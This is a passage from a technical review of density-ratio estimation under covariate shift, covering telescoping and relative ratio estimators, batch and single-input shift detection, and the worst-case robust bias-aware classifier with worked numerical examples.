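The solution of Rhodes and colleagues is to replace one easy classification with several hard ones. They insert intermediate distributions p_1, …, p_{m−1} between the source p_0 and the target p_m and write

R(x) = [p_0(x)/p_1(x)] × [p_1(x)/p_2(x)] × … × [p_{m−1}(x)/p_m(x)].

The procedure needs only samples:

1. Pair source examples x_0 with target examples x_m at random.
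2. Choose increasing numbers α_k from 0 to 1 and mix each pair as x_k = √(1 − α_k²)·x_0 + α_k·x_m. If both samples have the same variance, the mixtures keep it. For discrete inputs, replace one block of coordinates at a time instead.
3. Train one classifier for each pair of neighbouring datasets. The classifiers share most of a network's layers but have separate output heads, and each hidden unit has its own scale and bias for each classifier. The loss is the plain average of their logistic losses.
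4. For a new input, add up the estimated log ratios.

If the source is N(0,1) and the target is N(6,1), a direct classifier is right 99.9% of the time. With α_k = k/6, the intermediate distributions are N(1,1) through N(5,1). Classifiers for neighbouring pairs are right only 69% of the time, so their losses are informative. The log ratios for these pairs are 0.5 − x, 1.5 − x, and so on up to 5.5 − x, and their sum, 18 − 6x, is the exact log ratio of source to target.

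In the one-parameter problem, telescoping with 100 samples beat a single classifier with 100,000. In another artificial problem with 320 coordinates, it stayed accurate up to 80 nats, while single classifiers were badly wrong above 20 nats. In a model of handwritten digits, varying the number of steps between 5 and 30 changed the score by at most 0.03 bits per pixel. Mixing raw pixels instead of transformed ones had a larger effect, worsening the score from 1.23 to 1.33, but this was still better than a single classifier's 1.48. According to *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022), a later version lets the number of steps go to infinity, which removes the need to choose a number and improves performance.

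The last classifier trains on inputs around 5 and 6, but the formula also uses its output for inputs around 0, where it may be inaccurate. This problem doesn't appear in the example because the log ratios there are straight lines. Rhodes and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but report no trouble from it, and guess that the shared layers help. Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023) did find errors in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*. They put three intermediate distributions between two narrow bell curves centred at −1 and 1. Each of the four classifiers was accurate on its own training distribution but not on inputs from the two original curves, and the product of their estimated ratios was wrong everywhere the researchers checked.

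Srivastava and colleagues instead train one classifier to distinguish the source, the target and all the intermediate distributions at once. If the classes have equal weight, the estimated log ratio is the source logit minus the target logit. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this estimate is correct wherever any of the distributions has positive density. The intermediate distributions should overlap both the source and the target. In their toy problem, a single broad Cauchy distribution was enough. This design seems safer when source and target are far apart, though it too depends on finding distributions that fill the gap. Mixing the pixels of a rendering and a photograph, for example, produces something like a double exposure, and whether such images make useful intermediate distributions has to be tested.

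An accurate ratio may also be less useful than a crude one. If the exact ratio is near 0 for every photograph, scaling by it makes every prediction almost uniform. The methods in the next two subsections deliberately estimate something less extreme.

### Relative, clipped and trimmed ratios

A relative ratio replaces the denominator by a mixture of both densities. For R, with a mixing constant α between 0 and 1, this is

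R_α(x) = p_s(x) / [α·p_s(x) + (1 − α)·p_t(x)] = R(x) / [α·R(x) + 1 − α],

which never exceeds 1/α. With α = 0.5 and equal samples, R_α(x) is simply 2·P(s|x), so the error of 0.009 near 1 that changed R tenfold now changes the result by less than 1%.

Many papers do this to w instead, and inverting their result has a different effect. The inverse of the relative w is α + (1 − α)·R(x), which has a floor of α and no ceiling. The following values are for the bell curves N(0,1) and N(1,1), with α = 0.5:

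| x | R | Relative R | Inverse of relative w |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 33 | 1.94 | 17 |
| 0 | 1.65 | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

The relative R looks like the better choice for adjusting confidence. It removes the huge ratio at x = −3 and still falls towards 0 on the other side, whereas the inverse of the relative w never lowers the logits by more than half.

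Clipping is a cruder method that replaces every ratio above a ceiling with the ceiling and every ratio below a floor with the floor. It is easy to add to any estimator, but clipping only after training doesn't stop extreme examples from distorting the fit. A single source example far from all target inputs can dominate the KLIEP fit, because a very large ratio there lowers the loss.

Liu, Takeda and colleagues trim such examples during training. When applied to R, each step of their algorithm sorts the source examples by estimated ratio, ignores a chosen share with the highest values, and improves the KLIEP objective on the rest. With log-linear models the problem is convex, so the algorithm can reach the best solution. They warn against overusing trimming, since a very large ratio may reflect a real difference between the distributions.

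Laghuvarapu and colleagues drop target inputs instead. Their selective version of kernel mean matching adds a second set of weights, one between 0 and 1 for each target input. These weights must average at least τ, the share of inputs the user wants to keep. Inputs that the source sample cannot match tend to get weights near 0. The method then discards these inputs and repeats ordinary kernel mean matching on the rest. It abstains on discarded inputs rather than reporting a tiny ratio for them.

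### Ratios of learned features

Another way to bring source and target closer is to estimate the ratio on a neural network's features instead of on pixels. This works only if the features discard some information. Srivastava and colleagues make this point about the featurized method of Choi, Liao and Ermon, which passes inputs through an invertible network before training a domain classifier. An invertible map leaves the ratio unchanged, so it cannot bring the two distributions closer, and the method did poorly in Srivastava and colleagues' experiments.

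Lossy features can reduce the divergence between the two distributions. Keeping 10 of the 160 slightly shifted coordinates lowers the KL divergence from 20 nats to 1.25, which a domain classifier can handle easily. Little is lost if the other 150 describe lighting and surface texture that are irrelevant to the category. But if they include the clutter that makes some photographs hard to classify, cluttered and clean photographs can end up with the same ratio. Features trained to recognise objects may drop such cues, whereas features trained to separate renderings from photographs will keep every difference and bring back the saturation. The joint DRL model of Wang and colleagues, covered in a later section, lets the classification task influence the ratio network.

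Discarding information can also break the covariate shift assumption. Suppose the source is N(0,1), the target is N(1,1), and the label is "positive" if x > 0 and "negative" otherwise. The label depends on x in the same way in both distributions. But if the network keeps only |x|, an input with |x| = 3 is positive half the time in the source and 99.8% of the time in the target, and even a correct density ratio for |x| does not measure this change.

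### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

Older theory mostly assumed that the ratio has a fixed upper limit, which even two bell curves violate. Liu, Fan and colleagues drop this assumption in their 2026 paper on unbounded ratios. Their method estimates the relative form of w with a kernel method, cuts it off so that the final weight cannot exceed a threshold D, and converts it back to w. The cut-off comes before the conversion because the formula for converting back,

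w = (1 − α)·φ / (1 − α·φ),

where φ is the relative weight, explodes as φ approaches 1/α.

They assume that E_s[w^m] is finite for some m > 2 and that φ is smooth, with a smoothness index ι of at least 1/2. With n unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the error of φ shrinks at least as fast as n^(−ι/(2ι+1)), apart from constants, and no method can improve on this rate in general. For w itself, D grows with n, and the exponent in the bound works out at ι/(2ι+1) multiplied by (1 − 4/m). The bound therefore shrinks only if m is above 4. With ι = 1 and m = 10, halving the bound takes 8 times as much data for φ and 32 times as much for w. The constants can also be enormous. For two bell curves with means 3 apart, every moment of w is finite, but E_s[w⁵] is about 10³⁹. (Bell curves also fall outside the theorem strictly speaking, since it requires a compact input space.)

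Nagumo and Fujisawa study samples that contain outliers. They multiply each term of the KLIEP objective by a function v(x) that falls quickly away from the bulk of the data, for example exp(−Σx_j⁴), and add a penalty that sets unneeded coefficients to 0. The ratio may be unbounded as long as v(x) times the ratio is bounded. They also assume that the log-linear model is correct and that the relevant features are not too strongly correlated with each other or with the rest. If only k of d coefficients differ from zero, the sample size must grow in proportion to k³·log d. The error in the coefficients is then of order

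√(k·log d / n) + ε·ν·√k / (1 − ε),

where n is the number of clean examples in the smaller sample, ε is the share of outliers and ν measures how much weight they keep. The second term does not shrink with more data, so Nagumo and Fujisawa need either few outliers or outliers that v(x) almost removes. This allows heavy contamination, but someone must be able to tell in advance which inputs are outliers. In shift detection, target inputs far from the source are often the ones of interest, and a badly chosen v(x) would suppress them.

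Other guarantees concern averages that use the ratio. In *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, Enabe and Provasi (2026) train a network for w under hard constraints: the weights must average 1 over the source, and weighted source averages of chosen features must match the target averages. A penalty on the squared weights discourages extreme values. If no single loss exceeds C, the error in the estimated target loss, apart from sampling noise, is at most C times the source average of |w(x) − ŵ(x)|, where ŵ is the estimated ratio. Shi and colleagues estimate a model's error rates on the target and do assume bounded ratios. In their method, errors in the ratio matter even less because they are multiplied by the errors of a second model that predicts the outcomes, so a good outcome model can make up for a mediocre ratio estimate.

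Neither result guarantees an accurate estimate for an individual input. Suppose the source distribution is N(0,1), the target distribution is N(1,1), and the estimate of w is exact below x = 3 but 10 too low above it. Only 0.13% of source inputs are above 3, so the average error of w over the source is only about 0.013. But 2.3% of target inputs are above 3, and at x = 3 the estimated R is 0.46 instead of 0.08. A classifier that multiplies its logits by R would be too confident on all of these inputs.

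## Detecting a shift in a batch of inputs and in a single input

Density ratios can help determine whether a batch of new inputs comes from a different distribution than the training data, and whether the training data cover a particular input poorly. A shift can be easy to detect in a batch but hard to detect in a single input. For example, if source inputs follow N(0,1) and target inputs follow N(1,1), the best rule for guessing where an input came from is to answer "source" below x = 0.5 and "target" above it. This rule is right 69% of the time. On 100 inputs, half from each distribution, blind guessing gets 50% right on average, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. An accuracy of 69% is nearly four standard errors above that, so there is little doubt that the distributions differ. But the rule still misclassifies 31% of inputs. A stricter rule that flags only the 5% of source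 inputs above x = 1.64 catches just 26% of target inputs.

### Testing a batch with a domain classifier

A two-sample test decides whether two samples come from the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, analyse a version that uses a domain classifier. With equally many source and target inputs, it has five steps:

1. Label every input by its origin, shuffle them all together, and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
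2. Train a domain classifier on the training part.
3. Have it guess the origin of each held-out input, and compute its accuracy.
4. Compute the p-value, which is the probability of an accuracy at least this high if the two distributions were the same.
5. Report a shift if the p-value is below a level α chosen in advance, usually 0.05. This level is the false-alarm rate that the user accepts.

Testing on held-out inputs keeps the classifier from scoring well by memorising its training inputs. If the two distributions are identical, no classifier can do better than guessing on held-out inputs. Its accuracy on n of them is then roughly normal, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n), which gives the p-value. Another way to get the p-value is to shuffle the held-out labels many times and count how often the accuracy is at least as high as with the true labels. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous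 Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) does this with a nearest-neighbour classifier and 60 to 80 shuffles.

If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the probability of detecting the shift is approximately

Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.64 for α = 0.05. For the two bell curves, this comes to 99% with 100 held-out inputs and 53% with 20. With a single input there is nothing to test, since even a correct guess happens half the time by chance.

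A larger sample makes a shift easier to detect without changing the density ratio of any input. If the two means were 0.1 apart, the best possible accuracy would be 52%, but a test on 10,000 held-out inputs would still detect the shift 99% of the time. About 95% of inputs would have a ratio between 0.82 and 1.23, so scaling the logits by the ratio would change most confidences only slightly. A very small p-value therefore doesn't justify lowering confidence a lot.

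When the two samples differ in size, accuracy can be a poor measure of the shift. With ten source inputs for every target input, the most accurate rule for the bell curves predicts "target" only above x = 2.8. It is right 91.0% of the time, barely more than the 90.9% from always predicting "source". *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) attributes this to classifiers that minimise overall error, and suggests moving the cutoff. Moving it back to x = 0.5 and averaging the accuracies on the two samples gives 69% again.

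*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) identifies two further weaknesses: the test can't use the whole sample, because some of it goes into training, and accuracy is a coarse statistic with low power. The loss of power can be large. Suppose 99% of target inputs come from the source distribution and 1% are unlike anything in it. The best possible accuracy is 50.5%, and a test based on accuracy needs about 86,000 held-out inputs to detect the shift nine times out of ten. But 1,000 held-out target inputs would include about ten with a ratio near 0, while 1,000 source inputs would include none. If there were no shift, ten such inputs would all fall in the target sample only about once in a thousand times. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) avoids this loss of power by using the domain classifier's probabilities instead of its guesses. The odds computed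 from these probabilities give the density ratio up to a known constant, so the resulting test approximates a likelihood ratio test.

### Comparisons of batch tests

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is the best-known comparison of shift detectors. It used two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and altered the test sets by adding noise, rotating and shifting images, removing examples of one category, and making small adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier. Each change affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, and the detectors received between 10 and 10,000 test images. The paper used a significance level of 0.05 and averaged results over five random splits.

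Most of the detectors first reduced each image to a few numbers and then compared the two samples. One comparison was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Rabanser and colleagues ran it on each of the K numbers separately and reported a shift if the smallest p-value was below 0.05/K. The other was maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between feature averages that kernel mean matching minimises. The domain classifier had its own test, based on held-out accuracy. The share of shifts that four of these detectors found was as follows:

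| Detector | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category classifier's softmax outputs, KS | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Raw pixels, KS | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
| Domain classifier | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The softmax outputs of the ordinary category classifier did best overall, although the theory behind using them assumes label shift. The domain classifier did poorly with few images, probably because half of them are held out for testing. With 100 target images, it has only 50 to learn from, whereas the category classifier had already trained on at least 40,000 source images. Larger shifts were also much easier to detect. With 10,000 images, tests on the softmax outputs detected strong noise every time but weak noise only 10% of the time.

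The most powerful test can depend on the type of shift. *ASK-NN* (2026) reports that MMD and Hotelling's test, a classical test for differences in means, were the most powerful when the mean of a high-dimensional normal distribution changed, but that the paper's proposed nearest-neighbour test was the most powerful when the variance changed.

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) reproduced the KS and MMD results of *Failing Loudly* with a mean absolute error of 0.030 to 0.053. They then injected artificial changes into a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, and ran five tests on it. Three of the tests reported a shift in at least 98% of the blocks of rows that had no injected change. The KS test did so because the values in two identifier columns differed between the reference sample and the later rows even without an injected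 change. The test correctly detected this difference, but the result was useless for finding the injected changes.

A faster approximation of MMD did better after Pullu and colleagues set its threshold using blocks without injected changes. It detected 80.4% of the strong changes and raised false alarms in 3.2% of the unchanged blocks. It detected none of the weak changes, which altered less than 0.6% of the artificial labels tested alongside the inputs. These figures are rough because they come from one run per scenario.

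### Scoring a single input

Rabanser and colleagues say their framework cannot be used to tell whether a single input is out of distribution. At most, the domain classifier can rank inputs by how confidently it assigns them to the target, which gives the user some typical examples of what has changed. They also suggest that outlier detection may be more suitable when only a tenth of the inputs are unusual.

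In 2008, Hido and colleagues proposed a method for detecting outliers with a density ratio. *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* describes the method as starting from a training set without outliers and scoring each test input by its training density divided by its test density. The test density is that of the whole test set, including both ordinary inputs and outliers. *Efficient Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Non-stationarity Adaptation and Outlier Detection*, by Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, presents a closed-form estimator developed partly for this use.

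The score's scale depends on how many outliers the test set contains. If an input is 100 times as likely among outliers as in the training data, its ratio is 0.17 when outliers make up 5% of the test set and 0.02 when they make up half. The share of outliers therefore affects where a sensible cutoff would be, but not how the exact ratio ranks inputs. Published evaluations mostly avoid choosing a cutoff by reporting the AUROC, the probability that a random ordinary input gets a higher score than a random outlier. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the two bell curves, the exact ratio reaches only 0.76, because the curves overlap too much for any score to separate them well.

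This method also needs a batch of test inputs before it can score any of them. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead use a second distribution that requires only training data. They noticed that density models are strongly affected by features that have little to do with an input's category. For DNA sequences, the estimated density depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, and for pictures of clothing, on the number of black pixels. They therefore train a second "background" model on copies of the training inputs, after randomly changing some of the letters or pixels, usually 10% to 20%. The copies keep roughly the same overall composition but lose their finer patterns. The score is the log density under the original model minus the log density under the background model, so effects common to both models cancel out.

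| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC, density alone | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Digits (MNIST) | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| DNA of ten classes of bacteria | DNA of classes discovered later | 0.626 | 0.755 |

Ren and colleagues also trained a binary classifier to distinguish the original clothing pictures from their altered copies. In theory, its odds estimate the same ratio, but its AUROC was 0.455, slightly worse than guessing. They suspect that it learned features that reveal the alterations but don't help with unfamiliar inputs. Digits were in neither of its training samples, so there was no reason to expect its output on them to be accurate. A domain classifier trained on source and target inputs has less of this problem because it scores inputs from the distributions it was trained on.

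These results don't carry over directly to a classifier under covariate shift. Ren and colleagues count an input as out of distribution if it belongs to a category absent from the training data. Under that definition, a photograph of a truck is not out of distribution for a classifier trained on renderings of trucks, however different the two may look. Ren and colleagues also tuned their method on other unfamiliar inputs, such as pictures of letters or a separate set of newly discovered bacteria.

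### Why a detected shift may do no harm

Let e(x) be the probability that the classifier is wrong at input x. Under covariate shift, e(x) is the same in source and target. If the source covers the target, the importance weights w(x) average 1 over the source, and the change in the error rate is

E_t[e(x)] − E_s[e(x)] = E_s[w(x)·e(x)] − E_s[e(x)] = Cov_s(w(x), e(x)).

Accuracy falls only if the covariance is positive, which means that the inputs that become more common tend to be the ones the classifier gets wrong. In the bell curve example, a classifier that is wrong 40% of the time above x = 1 and 10% of the time elsewhere drops from 85% accuracy on the source to 75% on the target. If the difficult inputs are instead those below x = −1, its accuracy rises from 85% to 89%. The inputs, the density ratios and the result of any two-sample test on the inputs are the same in both cases.

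*Failing Loudly* includes two real examples. In COIL-100, which contains photographs of 100 objects from many angles, the source covered angles from 0° to 175° and the target covered 180° to 355°. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the target. The tests also detected a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, where the training sixes lean slightly further to the right. Rabanser and colleagues judged this shift harmless too.

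Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, ran a broader test of 15 existing detectors, using 14 shifts and two networks for tabular data that make predictions from a labelled training set without being retrained on it. They ran the detectors on batches of 128 inputs, with thresholds set for 5% false alarms on unshifted data. On the Adult income dataset, the shift raised accuracy by 9.4 percentage points, yet 12 of the 15 detectors raised an alarm almost every time. MMD flagged at least 68% of batches under each of the seven shifts the paper classed as harmful, but it also flagged every batch under five of the seven benign ones. Relative Mahalanobis distance, a score related to the likelihood ratio, raised fewer alarms under most benign shifts but caught only 40% to 67% of batches under five of the harmful ones.

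Their explanation is similar to the covariance formula. The change in accuracy depends only on how much probability moves into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes, but a detector that monitors inputs also reacts to changes elsewhere. Their detector, CALD, briefly retrains the last layers of the network to contradict the network's original predictions on the new batch while staying correct on some labelled source inputs. CALD raises an alarm if the retrained network can do both more easily than it can with source batches. It had the best balance of the methods compared, but it still raised an alarm at least 98% of the time on Bank Marketing, where the 4.4-point fall in accuracy counted as benign.

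CALD builds on an earlier test, Detectron. According to *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), Detectron trains a second model to disagree with the classifier on unlabelled target inputs, and flags a harmful shift if the two disagree much more often than they would on source inputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a different approach, a 2024 method by Amoukou and colleagues that trains a model to predict the classifier's errors directly and monitors those predictions over time. This in effect estimates e(x), the part of the formula that the density ratio leaves out.

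### Harm without a detectable shift

All of these methods can miss a change in the labels. Pullu and colleagues also used artificial data streams in which the rule for assigning labels changes but the distribution of inputs stays the same. On two families of these streams, an MMD test found every change, but only because it used the labels as well as the inputs.

Some harm is hard to detect in a batch because it affects few inputs. If the classifier is wrong on all of the 1% of inputs that are unfamiliar in the earlier example, overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point, and a test based on accuracy would usually miss the shift. A score for each input is more helpful, since an accurate density ratio would be close to 0 for the unfamiliar inputs.

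A few target labels can largely settle whether a shift harms the category classifier's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target, then checking the category classifier's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the sample. The method is a heuristic because the most unusual inputs may not be typical of the target.

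### What the joint DRL model detects

Wang and colleagues' joint DRL model estimates a density ratio for each input, and they describe this alone as detecting domain shift. They do not compare the ratios with those from unshifted data, or set a threshold or a false-alarm rate. Their clear photograph of a train has an estimated ratio of 2.232, and their cluttered one has a ratio of 1.004. Taken literally, 1.004 would mean that the cluttered photograph is about as typical of the renderings as of the photographs, which is hard to believe. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their trained weights lose the properties of density ratios, because the classifier's loss also shapes them. A user who wanted an alarm could score held-out source images and flag any new image whose ratio is below that of 95% of them. That would set the false-alarm rate at about 5%, but it would not show whether the classifier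 is wrong about the flagged images.

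## Why worst-case learning scales confidence by the density ratio

A density ratio can flag an unfamiliar input, but it doesn't determine how much the classifier's confidence should fall there. Multiplying the logits by R(x), by √R(x), or by the smaller of R(x) and 1 would all lower confidence where source data are scarce. Liu and Ziebart (2014) argue for R(x) using a game between a predictor and an adversary who picks labels to increase the predictor's loss. The predictor's best strategy is a softmax with its logits multiplied by R(x), which they call the robust bias-aware (RBA) classifier.

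### The game

The predictor chooses label probabilities f(k|x) for every category k and input x. The adversary then chooses label probabilities g(k|x), which determine the labels of the target inputs. The predictor pays the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that occurs. With natural logarithms, this is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. On average over the target, the predictor pays

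E_t[−Σ_k g(k|x) log f(k|x)].

An adversary with no restrictions would always pick the label that the predictor considers least likely, so the predictor could do no better than uniform probabilities. The labelled source data restrict the adversary. Let φ(x) be a list of features of the input. Labels drawn from g must reproduce the feature averages of each category in the source:

E_s[g(k|x) φ(x)] = c_k, where c_k = E_s[1(Y = k) φ(x)]

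and 1(Y = k) is 1 if the label is k and 0 otherwise. If one feature is the constant 1, the adversary has to keep the share of trucks in the source as it is. If another is brightness, it also has to keep the trucks' average brightness.

The adversary is restricted by averages over source inputs, but the loss is computed on target inputs, so the adversary has the most freedom where source inputs are rare. Liu and Ziebart point out that labels at the edges of the source distribution could take either value and hardly change the source averages.

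For example, suppose there are only two kinds of input, A and B, and two labels, positive and negative. A makes up 80% of the source and 20% of the target, so R is 4 at A and 0.25 at B. The only restriction is that 70% of source labels are positive. The adversary can then make every B positive if it lowers the positive share at A to 62.5%, or make every B negative if it raises the share at A to 87.5%. B is 80% of the target, so a predictor that guesses wrong about B will have a high loss.

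### From the game to the softmax

Because the loss is linear in g and convex in f, and both players choose from convex sets, a minimax theorem lets the adversary move first without changing the value of the game. A predictor that knows g does best by copying it, f = g, because the log loss is a proper scoring rule. Its expected loss at x is then the entropy of g, −Σ_k g(k|x) log g(k|x), which is 0 when the label is certain and log K when all K categories are equally likely. The adversary therefore chooses the g with the highest average entropy over the target that still reproduces the source averages.

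To solve this problem, one attaches a list of multipliers θ_k to the restriction for each category, and a multiplier μ(x) to the requirement that the probabilities at x add up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each g(k|x) is zero:

−p_t(x)·[log g(k|x) + 1] + p_s(x)·θ_k·φ(x) − μ(x) = 0.

The entropy contributes the factor p_t(x) because the game measures the loss on the target. The restrictions contribute p_s(x) because they concern source averages. Dividing by p_t(x) gives

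log g(k|x) = R(x)·θ_k·φ(x) − 1 − μ(x)/p_t(x).

The last two terms are the same for all categories, so they only make the probabilities add up to 1. Since f = g, the predictor's strategy is

f(k|x) = exp(R(x)·θ_k·φ(x)) / Σ_j exp(R(x)·θ_j·φ(x)).

This is the ordinary softmax with each logit θ_k·φ(x) multiplied by R(x). When the adversary becomes slightly more certain at x, it loses entropy in proportion to p_t(x), but the added certainty helps it meet the restrictions in proportion to p_s(x). It therefore concentrates its certainty where p_s(x) is large relative to p_t(x).

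In the example, the solution gives a positive label a probability of 0.746 at A and 0.517 at B. The source average is 0.8 × 0.746 + 0.2 × 0.517 = 0.70, as required. An ordinary classifier with the same single constant feature would predict a probability of 0.7 at both A and B.

### Confidence in the bell-curve example

With a source of N(0,1) and a target of N(1,1), R(x) = exp(0.5 − x). Suppose there are two categories and one logit is 2 higher than the other everywhere. The confidence is then 1/(1 + exp(−2R(x))):

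| x | R(x) | Scaled gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 33 | 66 | nearly 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.54 |

The classifier's confidence falls towards 50% on the right and rises to near certainty on the left. That certainty adds little to the expected loss on the target because almost no target inputs fall there. But a single wrong prediction at x = −3 would incur a loss of 66, compared with 0.78 at x = 3. Anyone using such a classifier on inputs from outside the stated target should probably cap the ratio.

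In practice, the gap would change, because the multipliers also depend on R. With the features 1 and x, the unscaled gap is linear in x. It grows as x increases, but R shrinks faster, so the confidence still approaches one half.

### Fitting the parameters with source labels

The multipliers θ_k are the classifier's parameters, and the best ones minimise its expected log loss on the target. This looks impossible without target labels. Writing Z(x) for the denominator of the softmax, the loss on one labelled input is

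−log f(y|x) = log Z(x) − R(x)·θ_y·φ(x).

Averaging over the target turns the R(x) in the last term into a change of distribution, since p_t(x)·R(x) = p_s(x). If the target covers the source, this leaves

E_t[−log f(Y|x)] = E_t[log Z(x)] − Σ_k θ_k·c_k.

The labels enter only through c_k, which the source data supply. The derivative of log Z(x) with respect to θ_k is R(x)·f(k|x)·φ(x), and the same change of distribution removes R(x) from its target average. The gradient of the target loss is therefore

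E_s[(f(k|x) − 1(Y = k))·φ(x)].

Each source example counts equally, whatever its density ratio. Liu and Ziebart contrast this with importance weighting, where a few examples with large w(x) can dominate the fit.

Ordinary backpropagation gives a different result. If a programmer computes −log f(y|x) on a source example and lets the software differentiate it, the gradient is

R(x)·(f(k|x) − 1(y = k))·φ(x),

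with an extra factor R(x). This is the gradient of the log loss on the source. In the bell-curve example, a source example at x = −3 would count about 400 times as much as one at x = 3, although the target has far more inputs near 3. To get the right gradient, the programmer can supply it by hand or multiply each example's loss by w(x), which cancels the factor.

Liu and Ziebart's algorithm starts with every parameter at 0, so all predictions are uniform. At each step it compares the feature averages in the source data with those implied by its own predictions, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. In the example with A and B, the first predictions imply that 50% of source labels are positive, and the parameter rises until they imply 70%. Because the loss is convex in θ, the algorithm reaches the global optimum. A regularisation term allows the averages to differ slightly,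 since averages from a finite sample are only approximate. The algorithm needs R at the source examples for training and at each new input for prediction.

### What the classifier's average uncertainty guarantees

Suppose the true label probabilities satisfy the restrictions, R is exact, and the target covers the source. The formula for the target loss then depends on the true labels only through c_k, so any two sets of label probabilities that satisfy the restrictions give the same expected loss. The fitted classifier's own probabilities f satisfy them too, because the gradient is zero. If the labels really followed f, its expected log loss would be its entropy. Hence, for the true labels,

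E_t[−log f(Y|x)] = E_t[−Σ_k f(k|x) log f(k|x)].

The right-hand side doesn't depend on labels, so under these premises one can compute the average log loss on the target from the predictions alone. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, call such a strategy an "equalizer rule" because its expected loss is the same under every distribution the restrictions allow.

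The example with A and B shows how far this is from calibration. Each row below gives true label probabilities that satisfy the restriction and are the same in source and target. The ordinary classifier predicts 0.7 everywhere.

| True positives at A | True positives at B | Log loss, ordinary | Log loss, RBA | ECE on target, RBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 100% | 0.42 | 0.667 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.74 | 0.667 | 0.01 |
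| 87.5% | 0% | 1.06 | 0.667 | 0.44 |

The RBA classifier's log loss equals its average entropy, 0.667, in every row, but it is calibrated only in the middle one. It is 52% confident about B in both the first and last rows, though its predictions there are always right in the first and always wrong in the last. Even its average prediction can be far off. It predicts a positive label with an average probability of 56% over the target inputs, while the true share of positives ranges from 17.5% to 92.5%. The identity constrains only one average over all target inputs, so errors on different inputs can cancel out.

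With real samples, the loss may not equal the entropy, but it cannot exceed it if the restrictions allow some slack and the true averages lie within that slack. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017) credits the proof that this bound holds with high probability to *Shift-Pessimistic Active Learning Using Robust Bias-Aware Prediction* (Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart, 2015). The 2015 paper applies the bound to active learning, where a program chooses which inputs people should label next, which requires estimating where its predictions are likely to be wrong.

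Entropy also never exceeds log K, the loss of uniform predictions, so if an RBA classifier's target loss is higher than that, one of the bound's premises must be false.

### The 2014 experiments

Liu and Ziebart tested RBA on four two-category datasets from the public UCI repository. For each dataset, they drew 50 pairs of samples, each with an unrepresentative source and a representative target. They compared RBA with logistic regression (a softmax trained on the source without reweighting) and with importance-weighted logistic regression. In their reply to the conference reviewers, they reported the following average log losses, using base-2 logarithms, so uniform predictions score 1 bit.

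| Dataset | Inputs | Logistic regression | Importance-weighted | RBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 3.90 | 2.98 | 0.95 |
| Car | 1,728 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 958 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.97 |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

The chart of averages in the published paper shows the same pattern. RBA did significantly better than uniform predictions on all four datasets. The other two methods did significantly worse than uniform on the first three, even though Liu and Ziebart had regularised them heavily to keep their losses down.

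One reviewer objected that RBA was in most cases only marginally better than a uniform guess, and asked whether the artificial shifts had made the problem too hard. "Marginally better" is a fair description of the results on Mushroom and Tic-tac-toe. A calibrated classifier with a constant confidence of 63% would get an average loss of 0.95 bits. Liu and Ziebart replied that beating "I don't know" was difficult on these tasks, and that real systems need predictors that can give this answer when appropriate.

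On Nursery, RBA's cautious predictions raised its log loss, because the patterns that logistic regression learned from the source also held in the target. Even on Car, importance weighting did better than RBA on some of the 50 samples. The actual case is often not the worst case, and nothing in the unlabelled data shows in advance whether it will be. The experiments measured log loss and did not check calibration separately.

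### The choice of features

The features determine how much the source data restrict the adversary. With few features, the adversary can satisfy every restriction by being certain about the labels of inputs that are rare in the target, which leaves its label probabilities near uniform on the rest of the target. Liu and Ziebart acknowledge this and advise choosing features that stop the classifier from "pushing" its certainty away from the target.

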